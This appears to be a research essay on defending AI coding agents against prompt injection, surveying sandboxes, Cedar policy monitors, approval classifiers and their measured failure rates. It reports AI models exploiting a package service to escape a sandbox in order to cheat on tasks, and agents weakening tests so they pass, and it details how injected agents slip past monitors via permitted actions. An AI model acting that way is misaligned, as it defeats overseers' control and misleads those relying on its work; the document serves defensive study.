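A sandbox protects only the machine it runs on. NVIDIA warns that a poisoned hook configuration in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. The team's automated build system needs its own sandbox, and someone should review changes to files that run automatically before those changes reach colleagues.

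### Leash tries to join the layers

Leash, an open-source tool from the security company StrongDM, applies Cedar rules to an agent's tool calls and to its effects on the machine. Ecosyste.ms' *Leash by StrongDM*, a copy of the project's introduction, explains that the agent runs in one container while a second container monitors its system calls and enforces the policy. StrongDM's *Agent Security Charter* describes the parts that supply the information:

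- eBPF programs on the kernel's security hooks intercept file operations, new programs and network connections.
- A proxy decrypts web traffic and checks requests, including calls to MCP tools.
- Cedar rules decide what to allow.

Leash also matches MCP calls with the file and network activity it records. In principle, this fills most of the gaps in the first table. In the running example, a developer could allow file access in /work/app and connections to the package registry and the git host. The developer could also forbid the MCP tool that deletes a repository. The file rule would apply when the test program tried to open the cloud key, even though the agent never declared that access. The MCP rule would cover the repository deletion, which the kernel can't distinguish from other traffic.

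The documentation also shows some weak points in Leash. It shares the real project folder with the agent's container, so an editor outside the container can still act on a file the agent has changed. On first use, Leash offers to share the folder that holds the agent's own configuration, which NVIDIA would keep the agent from changing. It also automatically passes common API keys into the container, such as the one Claude Code uses to contact its model. That makes setup easy, but a hijacked agent may be able to read the keys.

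The introduction to Leash claims that it captures every file access and network connection, but gives no test results. There seems to be no independent test of whether Leash's monitoring is complete, whether it links tool calls to the right effects, or whether it withstands a hostile agent. Such claims need checking, as the withdrawn claim about Governed MCP shows.

### A test of each layer and both together

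A fair test would give the same agent the same coding tasks and planted instructions under four conditions: no checkpoint, tool-call rules alone, kernel rules alone, and both together. All the rules would have to express the same policy, as far as each layer allows. The attacks should include direct tool calls, programs the agent builds, actions on remote services, and files that other programs use later. To measure delayed harm, the testers would have to open, build and commit each project outside the sandbox after the session. They should check the machine and the services directly, since a monitor's log leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

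The testers should also record whether the model followed each planted instruction. If it ignored nearly all of them, all four conditions would look safe and the test would reveal little about the checkpoints. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) treats resistance to injection and control over execution as independent problems, because prompt injection can still succeed against a perfectly sandboxed agent.

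Existing results can't predict how well the combination would work. Let t be the share of violations that tool-call rules miss and k the share that kernel rules miss. If adding a second layer doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the share b that both miss must lie in this range:

max(0, t + k − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(t, k)

In the ActPlane test, text patterns missed between 60% and 66% of violations (t), and ActPlane missed about 23% (k). Together, the two layers could have missed between 0% and about 23%, depending on how many violations both missed. A system that enforced both could also have mishandled between 28 and 46 of the 76 obedient runs, since text patterns mishandled 28 and ActPlane mishandled 18.

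## What can an injected agent do without breaking a rule?

Suppose the monitor checks every effect, nobody can tamper with it, and the developer has written sensible rules. The attacker has changed only the agent's goal. In the running example, the agent can no longer open the cloud key, because no rule allows it. But the agent may still edit files in /work/app, download packages and push code to the git host, and the attacker can use each of these permissions for something the developer didn't intend.

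### The confused deputy

Norman Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder that held its usage statistics and also the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

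The system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, when it should have checked whether the user who chose the file could. Hardy's remedy was to make the user give the compiler a reference that carries its own permission, much like Portico's handles, instead of a bare file name. A user who can't open the billing file then can't supply a reference to it.

An injected agent is a deputy of this kind, using the developer's permissions to carry out a request from the README's author. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection in the same terms and argues that two common responses are incomplete. Filtering out malicious text doesn't reduce the agent's authority, and limiting that authority without considering who influenced a request addresses only part of the cause.

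Ideally, an action caused by the README would run with only the README author's permissions, and that author has none on this machine. This was feasible for the compiler because the file name arrived as a separate argument from a known user. But a model generates each request from one long prompt, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence led to it.

### The lethal trifecta

A confused deputy can leak secrets when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions, or no way to receive the data.

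Even with the cloud key blocked, the agent in the running example has all three: it reads an untrusted README, it can reach an outside git host, and it can read the company's private source code in /work/app, which it must do to repair that code. An open-source project is in a much better position, because its code is already public and blocking the key may remove the last secret.

But the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no access to secrets or the network can still add a flaw to the code it is editing, as long as it reads untrusted content and has permission to write. Splitting the task into stages, as Wang and Zheng propose, therefore protects the developer's data much better than it protects the patch.

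### The identical-requests argument

A simple argument shows why better enforcement can't remove all of these harms:

1. A policy takes the sequence of requests that the monitor has observed so far and returns a verdict on the latest one.
2. Suppose an honest run and an injected run produce the same sequence.
3. The policy then gives both runs the same verdict at every step.
4. If the policy never blocks the honest run, it permits the whole attack.

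In symbols, let v(r) be everything the monitor observes during a run r, and let M be the policy. For an honest run h and an attack a,

v(h) = v(a) ⇒ M(v(h)) = M(v(a))

A policy that is partly random, or that relies on a language model's judgement, has the same limitation. If it receives the same record for both runs, it is equally likely to refuse either one.

Requests that a monitor can't tell apart can do different amounts of harm. A kernel rule can't distinguish a correct fix from a backdoor if both are writes to the same file, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't distinguish two uploads to the same git host. Other requests are identical down to the last character, and the harm depends on whether the developer wanted the action. For example, an agent may use the same command to delete an old branch whether the developer or a stranger asked for it, but in the second case the deletion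 is sabotage.

The argument also shows why narrow policies help. Let Hₜ be the set of records that honest runs of task t can produce. A policy that serves every task the developer might assign has to allow

H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ H₃ ∪ …

and an attack can imitate any run in that whole collection. A policy written only for "fix this failing test" has to allow a much smaller set. This fits the results for Progent, whose initial rules for each request stopped most attacks before it made any updates.

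### What Schneider's theorem adds

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) argues more generally that if a monitor works by watching a single run step by step and stopping the program before a violation, it can enforce only safety properties, which say that some definite bad thing never happens. Whether a run violates the policy must depend on that run alone, and every violation must occur at a particular step and be impossible to undo later.

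"Never connect to a host that isn't on the list" is a safety property. "Eventually fix the test" isn't, because an agent that hasn't fixed the test yet may still do so. "The uploads reveal nothing about the cloud key" isn't one either, because checking it would require comparing this run with the runs that would have occurred if the key had been different.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead of such a policy. The earlier rules on history and data labels are stricter in this way, so they block some harmless uploads.

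The requirement that "the agent acts for the developer" fails before Schneider's theorem applies, because two runs can give the monitor the same record even when the agent acts for the developer in only one of them. The identical-requests argument therefore doesn't follow from the theorem, but both mean that the developer has to accept some attacks, refuse some honest work or give the monitor more information.

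### Where the argument stops applying

Many attacks depend on a request that the agent's legitimate task never needs. Fixing a failing test doesn't require reading the cloud key, so a policy for that task can refuse the read without blocking legitimate work. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further and offers the model only the tools that the current step needs. An attack that needs any other tool at that step fails by construction, however well the attacker words the instruction, but this guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use the tools the model still has.

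A monitor with more information can also distinguish runs that a simpler one can't. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares two runs in which the user asks an agent to diagnose a failed deployment. In both, the agent ends by sending production traffic to the selected version of the software, an action the rules permit. In the unsafe run, the agent selected a version earlier that nobody had reviewed. A monitor without a memory receives the same final request in both runs, while one that keeps the history can stop the unsafe run.

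Information about where a value came from helps in a similar way. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, examines four payment tasks in which the user's request doesn't name the recipient's account. Rules derived from that request alone can't restrict the account number, so the attacker's number passes. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history, and it blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. The same rule would block payment of a legitimate first bill from a new supplier, so the extra information reduces the tradeoff between stopping attacks and allowing legitimate work but doesn't eliminate it. Data labels and CaMeL, from the earlier section, work on the same principle.

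A longer history of an agent's actions doesn't always reveal an injection. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), the attacks that got past two defences based on an agent's sequence of actions mostly used planted instructions about how to use a tool. The tool names, arguments and general order of steps can all remain valid even though the agent is now choosing them to serve the attacker's goal instead of the user's. Tracking where text came from may not help either, because honest and planted text often arrive through the same permitted tool. In the running example, the same author wrote both the useful and the malicious parts of the README.

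### When the attacker supplies the context

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a related argument about the agent's own decisions. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. Nothing in the email looks like an attack, and if the claim is true, the agent should act on it. An agent can't process legitimate refunds if it ignores all such claims, but if it believes them, anyone who writes a plausible email can trick it into paying.

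They conclude, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can invent a fact that would make the action appropriate if true, such as who sent or authorized a request. Even when the agent identifies everyone correctly, the attacker can invent a reason the action would serve the user, such as that an important client has been waiting for days.

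This argument is persuasive when the text is the only evidence. But a harness can also check for approval outside the text. It can look up the department head's decision in the company's records, or accept only a signed approval, so that a false sentence in an email has no effect. The same applies to a README that claims the maintainers have authorized a change. The difficult cases are those with no such record, including most judgements about whether a piece of code is a good idea.

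The researchers' experiments show how easily an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. They gave models a tool for sending email but asked them only to summarise messages, so any reply was an error. LLaMA-3.3-70B replied in 54.0% of cases when the message falsely claimed that the assistant had authorization, and in 49.8% when it contained a neutral request. The false claim therefore made little difference, and the main problem was that the model didn't respect the limits of its task. SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied more often, in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases respectively.

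In a stronger test, an automated attacker adjusted the context of its messages to an email assistant and succeeded 96.7% of the time, while fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time. These are email tasks, so the rates may not carry over to coding. A task-specific rule would have solved the problem in the summarising test, because an agent that only summarises messages doesn't need a tool for sending them.

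### Four permissions an attacker can misuse

The harms that remain in the running example depend on which permission the agent misuses:

| Permission | Possible harm | Assumption that fails | Control that narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the git host | The company's source code reaches an account the attacker can read | An approved host serves only the developer's purposes | Approve a particular account and repository |
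| Use the developer's git credential | The agent changes or deletes other projects | Whoever presents the credential acts for its owner | Issue a credential for one repository and a few actions |
| Write in /work/app | The agent damages work or weakens a test until it passes | A change inside the folder can't do much harm | Hold changes in a separate layer and protect files the task doesn't need |
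| Submit code for people to merge | A hidden flaw reaches the company's customers | The reviewer will notice | Independent review, and tests the agent can't edit |

#### An allowed destination

A rule that names only a host allows requests to every account on that host. To enforce a more specific rule, the checkpoint needs the account, the repository and the kind of request, which it can get from a narrow tool or from a proxy that decrypts traffic. It can then allow pushes to the team's repository and downloads from the package registry, and refuse all other requests to those two hosts.

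An agent can expose a private file by pushing it to a public repository, even if the developer approved that repository as a destination. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) addresses this with a runtime that sits between an agent and its tools. The runtime separately checks whether the agent may perform an operation and whether this data may go to this recipient. For some highly sensitive data, a person has to approve the exact contents and recipient, and the approval works only once.

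In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorized. But Zhang states that a prompt injection may still lead to a harmful action that the task's policy permits, and such an action wouldn't count as unauthorized. Zhang also says that once a git host or another service has received data, Agent libOS can't control how that service stores the data or whom it passes it to.

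An agent may also be able to exploit flaws in a service it is allowed to use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a July 2026 evaluation reached the internet by exploiting a package service that their sandbox let them use. They did this largely to cheat on their tasks and didn't need instructions from an outside attacker.

#### A valid credential

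The git host can check that a credential is genuine but not why the agent is using it. If the developer's credential covers forty repositories, the agent can do damage in all of them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a cooperative agent can also stray beyond its assignment because the credential allows it.

The paper proposes two layers of rules. The owner of the data sets a maximum allowance, and a separate policy for each agent can reduce it but never raise it. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments that the agent controls, so that the agent can't drop its identity and claim the owner's full allowance. Some actions also need a person's approval, given over a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. The approval covers the request as it stands, so nobody can change the request afterwards.

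Keeping the credential outside the agent's machine, as Airlock does, stops an attacker from copying it and using it later. But an injected agent can still have it applied to any request the policy allows. Abdollahi and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't establish the intent behind a permitted action.

They also mention a smaller leak, in which a service may accidentally repeat a credential in its reply to the agent. They suggest credentials based on public-key cryptography, which let a program prove that it holds a secret without sending it. For the running example, the most useful step is probably the much simpler one of using a short-lived credential that can push to new branches of one repository and can't delete anything.

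#### Write access to the project

Writing in /work/app is the agent's job, so the rules have to allow it. The agent can therefore delete a week of uncommitted work, though a separate layer like Sandlock's makes this easy to undo. Less obvious damage is harder to deal with. An agent that has to make a failing test pass can fix the bug, or it can change the test so that it no longer checks anything. In both cases, the agent edits files inside the project folder and the test then passes.

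If the fault is in the program rather than the test, the developer can make the test files read-only for this task. The harness can also run the original tests on a clean copy of the project after the agent finishes, which catches a weakened test even when the agent had a good reason to edit that file. Neither measure helps if the agent adds something harmful that the tests don't exercise. The editor settings and git hooks discussed in the previous section are the most urgent files to protect, because they can run before anyone looks at the patch.

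#### Code that people later merge

An agent can make the same requests whether it writes a legitimate fix or one with a backdoor. In both cases it reads the same files, edits the same function, runs the same tests and pushes to the same branch. A monitor that doesn't evaluate what the code does has no basis for treating the two runs differently. In ordinary coding work, this is the case that most closely matches the identical-requests argument. It can also do the most harm, because merged code may run on the company's servers with permissions the agent never had.

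The Cedar policy in the running example keeps ordinary developers' agents from pushing to the main branch. This leaves the decision to a reviewer who, unlike the monitor, can read the patch and knows what the task was. The protection then depends on how well the reviewer reads the patch. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover malicious patches, because it excludes attacks that change only the content of a text.

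Several controls make the reviewer's job easier. The task can limit the patch to a few files, so that unexpected changes stand out. A project can require a second reviewer, other than the person who started the agent, for new dependencies, build scripts and code that checks passwords or permissions. Automated scanners can look for known kinds of flaw. But a classical result in computability theory implies that no program can determine for every possible patch whether it will behave harmfully, so people always bear some of this risk.

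### How often such attacks succeed

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured what gets past a strict monitor. The tests used 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools for reading email, writing files and changing settings on industrial equipment. The strictest monitor ties the agent's permissions to the current task and restricts where confidential data may go. A program independent of the monitor then checked each action's real effect against what the user had authorized.

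| Model | Proposed the attacker's action | Attack took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% of runs | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% of runs | 7.7% |
| Simulated model under the attacker's control | Always | 23.1% |

The first two rows come from real models, with 156 attacks on each, so the monitor let through about two attacks on one model and twelve on the other. Both models are small and dated, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence. The last row is a simulation in which the model always obeys and tries every variant of every attack in the researchers' collection. The simulation is a better guide to the worst case, but only for these 13 tasks, none of which involves a coding agent.

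Every attack that got through in the simulation stayed within the policy. The agent wrote a false report to a file it was supposed to write, or sent a permitted email containing a link to a fraudulent site. Aljumaily and colleagues say that more checking of arguments can't reduce these remaining attacks. Better checks did stop many other attacks. Of 33 attack variants that worked, a plain list of permitted tools would have admitted 27, carefully written checks on arguments 6, and the strictest monitor 1.

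They also simulated human approval. Asking a person to approve only the most dangerous actions made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked every attack of that kind. Asking for approval of ordinary actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. The simulation assumed that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and that 40% of runs without an attack involve untrusted text. A coding agent reads untrusted text in nearly every session, so its reviewer would face many more requests and probably catch fewer of the bad ones.

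The simulated attacks averaged only 0.69 on the researchers' 0-to-10 harm scale when the strictest monitor was in place. But the researchers rated each action by the tool used, regardless of content. Running a shell command scores 8 and deleting a file scores 7, while writing a file scores 3 whatever it contains. That may be reasonable for an office assistant that writes reports, but a coding agent mainly produces files that other people will run, and writing a backdoor into one of them would also score 3.

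## Who writes and approves the rules, and how accurately?

A monitor enforces a mistaken rule exactly as written. Suppose the developer in the running example wants the agent to push only to new branches but writes a rule that also allows pushes to existing ones. The agent could then overwrite a colleague's work even if Cedar, the harness and the kernel all function correctly.

Accurate rules are especially hard to write for coding agents. A shop's refund rules change slowly, so the shop can spend weeks getting them right. A coding agent may fix a test and repair the deployment script on the same day, and the two tasks need different files, hosts and credentials. The developer must write either separate rules for each task or one set broad enough for both. The broader set gives a prompt-injected agent more access to misuse.

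A language model could write the rules from plain-language instructions. Alternatively, a person or a model could judge each action as it comes up, so nobody has to predict what the agent will need.

### From plain language to Cedar

Few developers know Cedar, but most can describe what an agent should be allowed to do. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that translates such descriptions into Cedar rules. They work at Sondera, the company that publishes Cedar hooks for coding agents. Their system has four steps:

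1. A program generates a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's MCP tools.
2. A language model reads the schema, the agent's instructions and any policy documents, and drafts the rules.
3. Cedar's validator and analysis tools look for syntax errors, names that aren't in the schema, rules that have no effect and rules that contradict each other. The model receives the errors and tries again, up to three times.
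4. A second model judges whether the rules match the original text.

Step 3 can check the form and consistency of the rules, but not whether they express what the author meant. Suppose the developer writes, "The agent may push only after the tests pass, and only to new branches unless a maintainer started it." A model could translate this as:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"push_code", resource)
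when { context.session.tests_passed && context.session.new_branch };

permit (principal, action == Action::"push_code", resource)
when { context.session.role == "maintainer" };
```

Both rules are valid and they don't conflict. But the second lets a maintainer's agent push when the tests have failed, although the developer meant the exception to cover only the choice of branch. A correct version keeps the exception inside the first condition:

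```
permit (principal, action == Action::"push_code", resource)
when {
  context.session.tests_passed &&
  (context.session.new_branch || context.session.role == "maintainer")
};
```

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give a similar example about company payments and note that such mistakes are hard to spot by reading the policy. The second model in step 4 might notice the error, but its judgement is not guaranteed to be correct.

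Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks with medical records. Researchers on an earlier project had written an 88-rule policy for these tasks in English and had converted 23 of them by hand into working checks. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the whole policy, added some limits that a model had copied from the earlier project's code, and replayed recorded agent runs against the result.

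The comparison used runs that the 23 hand-written checks had already kept free of violations. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs in which the prompt tried to provoke a violation. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the written policy, which seems right. But the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, so a hospital couldn't use the agent.

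The replay probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, and a live agent could have done so after a refusal. Still, the study measured only how much the rules block, so it doesn't show whether the agent can do its job under them. Mondl and colleagues report from their field tests that overly narrow rules lead developers to disable protection entirely.

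### Approving a target before writing the rules

AutoCedar, by Vatsa and colleagues, gives the verifier something more specific to check. Before a model writes the policy, a reviewer approves what it must achieve. AutoCedar expresses this as floors, which are sets of requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. If A(P) is the set of requests that policy P allows for some action, F is everything the floors require and C is everything the ceilings permit, then the policy must satisfy

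F ⊆ A(P) ⊆ C

In the push example, a ceiling could forbid every push before the tests pass. The faulty policy would fail this check, and the solver would return a specific request that the policy wrongly allows, such as a maintainer's agent pushing after a failed test. AutoCedar then prompts the model to tighten the policy, or to loosen it if a floor fails.

AutoCedar splits the requirements into single conditions and shows the reviewer each one in plain English beside the sentence it came from, so the reviewer doesn't have to read Cedar. Once the reviewer approves them, a program calculates the floors and ceilings.

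Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with direct generation on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. GPT-6-Luna wrote a policy equivalent to the correct one in 132 cases when it worked directly from the text and in 178 when it used AutoCedar. They also tested both methods on 316 access requests from documents about healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's schema could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Direct generation could express 253 but decided only 109 correctly.

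AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 met their own floors and ceilings, but 19 were wrong because those bounds were wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. This is the worse kind of error when confining an agent, because the developer would notice a missing permission much sooner than an extra one.

Errors can also come from the schema. In one of their examples, a musician wants members of her band to be able to download her album. If the schema records only that a user is a "band member", not which band they belong to, the rule lets members of every band download it. No later check can detect this, because the floors and ceilings are written in the same schema. Similarly, a coding policy that lets "team members" push could let them push to other teams' repositories.

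With AutoCedar, reviewers approve a list of short conditions instead of reading a policy. That is easier, but Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested it with human reviewers, and a hurried developer may approve a wrong condition as readily as a wrong command.

### How often models write the right policy

RAISE tests how well models write Cedar in one attempt without help from a verifier. Zhou and colleagues gave each model 375 scenarios, each with a requirement in English and a schema. A policy counted as correct only if it was valid and passed every check in a target that AutoCedar generated. They also trained two smaller open-weight models, first on verified policies and then with feedback about the checks the models' own attempts had failed.

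| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on verified policies | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, also trained with feedback | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with both kinds of training | 99.7% | 48.0% |

Passing a validator is weak evidence that a policy is correct. As the two columns show, leading models almost always write valid Cedar, but about two thirds of their policies allow or deny something they shouldn't.

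After the first stage of training, the 9B model had a success rate of 42.9%. When the researchers told it which checks it had failed and let it revise its policy, the rate rose to 64.0%. Telling it only that it had failed raised the rate by two percentage points.

The trained models may owe some of their lead over the larger ones to having learned how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous sentences, because AutoCedar supplied the targets for both training and testing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. On a separate benchmark, the two trained models got 43.4% and 52.5% of policies right, but the larger models weren't tested on it.

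The best result came from a much narrower problem, which covered one imaginary organisation with a fixed schema and six actions, such as reading and sharing documents. The 9B model solved 7.8% of new cases before training and 94.9% (243 of 256) after training on 1,024 examples from the same organisation. A company with a stable set of narrow tools might therefore get reliable rules from a model, but a coding agent with a general shell has no comparably small set of actions.

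### Testing whether an agent needs a permission

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, take permissions away from coding agents to test what they need to finish their work, which the medical-record and policy-writing tests don't show. They study the instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, that many repositories contain for coding agents. These files explain how to build and test the project, but an attacker can add a request for something unrelated.

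In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the instruction file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside server. Aletheia proceeds as follows:

1. A language model translates the file into a list of permissions. Here they are reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all of these permissions, and the project's tests check the result.
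3. Aletheia restores the project, removes one permission and runs the same task again. It repeats this for each permission, always starting from the full list.
4. If the tests pass both with and without a permission, Aletheia reports it as unnecessary and flags the file as suspicious.

Before it draws this conclusion, Aletheia checks that the removal reduced the agent's access. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder. Testing a list of n permissions takes n + 1 runs.

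In tests, Aletheia flagged all 314 instruction files with planted attacks and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, or 3.5%. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The study compares each restricted run with one that has full permissions, but doesn't compare Aletheia with other ways of detecting attacks.

All the tests used one model and one small task, renaming a function. A permission that a rename doesn't need may be essential for a release, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each kind of task. The agent may also be able to work without either of two permissions but not without both, for example when either of two editing tools would do. And a restricted run may fail because the agent made a mistake rather than because it lacked a permission.

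Even so, Aletheia checks whether the agent can finish a real task with less access, which a Cedar validator can't do. It would work well as a second step after a model has drafted the rules, provided the project has good tests.

### Asking a person each time

When a person approves actions at run time, nobody has to predict what the agent will do. The person knows the task and can consider the exact command. But people tend to review commands less carefully after many requests.

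Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object when a decision seems worth reading.

Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of these, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better on their own machines. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the alternative to manual approval. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

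Prompts also fail because people can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. The paper gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, which can contain any code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or the need to keep moving, so a tool shouldn't treat it as growing trust.

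People may also grow less careful when reviewing finished code, and that review is the last defence against a hidden flaw in a patch. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

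Better code from newer agents could explain some of this, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. But the patches didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. Rotating reviewers, as they suggest, takes so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify it.

Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group approved every action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

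The group that set its own rules blocked less overreach than the other two groups, 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved by hand 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Developers may write firmer rules, and 18 actions are too few to produce much fatigue. Still, the result suggests that people who can set limits may not do so.

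### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code and Codex now offer modes in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode decides.

Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing inside the project. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Text planted in a README therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

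The classifier works in two stages. A quick check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model considers the same action again and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage corrects many false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through, as Anthropic's own tests show:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
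| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Allows the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allows the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the work's history.

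In the Tether tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. This may be compatible with the 0.4% figure, because each run contains many actions. At 0.4% per action, a run of 25 actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false refusal.

In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did. Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of Claude's resistance in this test therefore came from the model itself, and the reviewer made a larger difference in Codex.

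Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that in July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that planted text could defeat the automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex. A low average failure rate doesn't help much against an attacker who has found an input that works.

Auto mode is a clear improvement for developers who would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic says it could be a step backwards for those who read each request carefully, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment. The classifier doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project, so it wouldn't catch a backdoor in the patch.

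### Four wrong refusals a day

A small calculation shows why even fairly accurate rules may not last. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions a day, and the rules wrongly refuse 2% of harmless ones. That makes about

200 × 0.02 = 4

wrong refusals a day, or 20 in a working week. If they occur independently, the chance of a day without any is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

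Now suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. The agent attempts a harmful action once every 50 working days, and in that time the developer deals with about 200 wrong refusals. Even if the rules block every harmful action, the developer learns from experience that a refusal is almost always a mistake.

Three of the four daily refusals involve Python scripts, so the developer adds a rule that allows any Python command. Wrong refusals fall to one a day. Suppose the original rules stopped 90% of harmful actions, and 30% of the ones they stopped could also run as Python scripts. The share that gets through rises from 10% to

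1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 37%

This assumes that the distribution of harmful actions stays the same. An attacker who expects the Python rule can put the whole attack in a script, where rules on commands won't stop any of it. A kernel sandbox would still apply to the script, so it is worth keeping one underneath the rules.

The developer could instead allow only the scripts that the rules blocked. That would keep most of the protection, but it would take a few minutes each time, and next week's task will use different scripts.

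### How rules change after deployment

Anthropic's usage data suggest that many developers choose the broad rule. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that always allows certain shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

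Auto mode sensibly suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs. The figures come from one company and describe permissions that users added to avoid prompts. They don't cover carefully written Cedar policies or policies that a model generated for a particular task.

To measure how much rules loosen over time, researchers could follow several hundred projects for six months, with some using hand-written rules, some generated rules and some a classifier. They would save every version of the rules and record which refusal led to each change. For plain Cedar rules, they could use Cedar Analysis to check whether an edit allowed more than before. The drift after a given number of weeks is the set of requests that the policy allows by then but the original didn't. They would also need to know how many of the added permissions the agents used, and whether anyone later removed them.

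People who don't work for the vendors should judge a sample of both refused and allowed actions, since a log can't show which decisions were wrong. If most policies come to allow any shell command within a few months, developers should focus on limits that don't change with the task, such as a sandbox that never contains the cloud key. If generated policies stay narrow and agents still finish their work, writing rules for each task is worth the effort.
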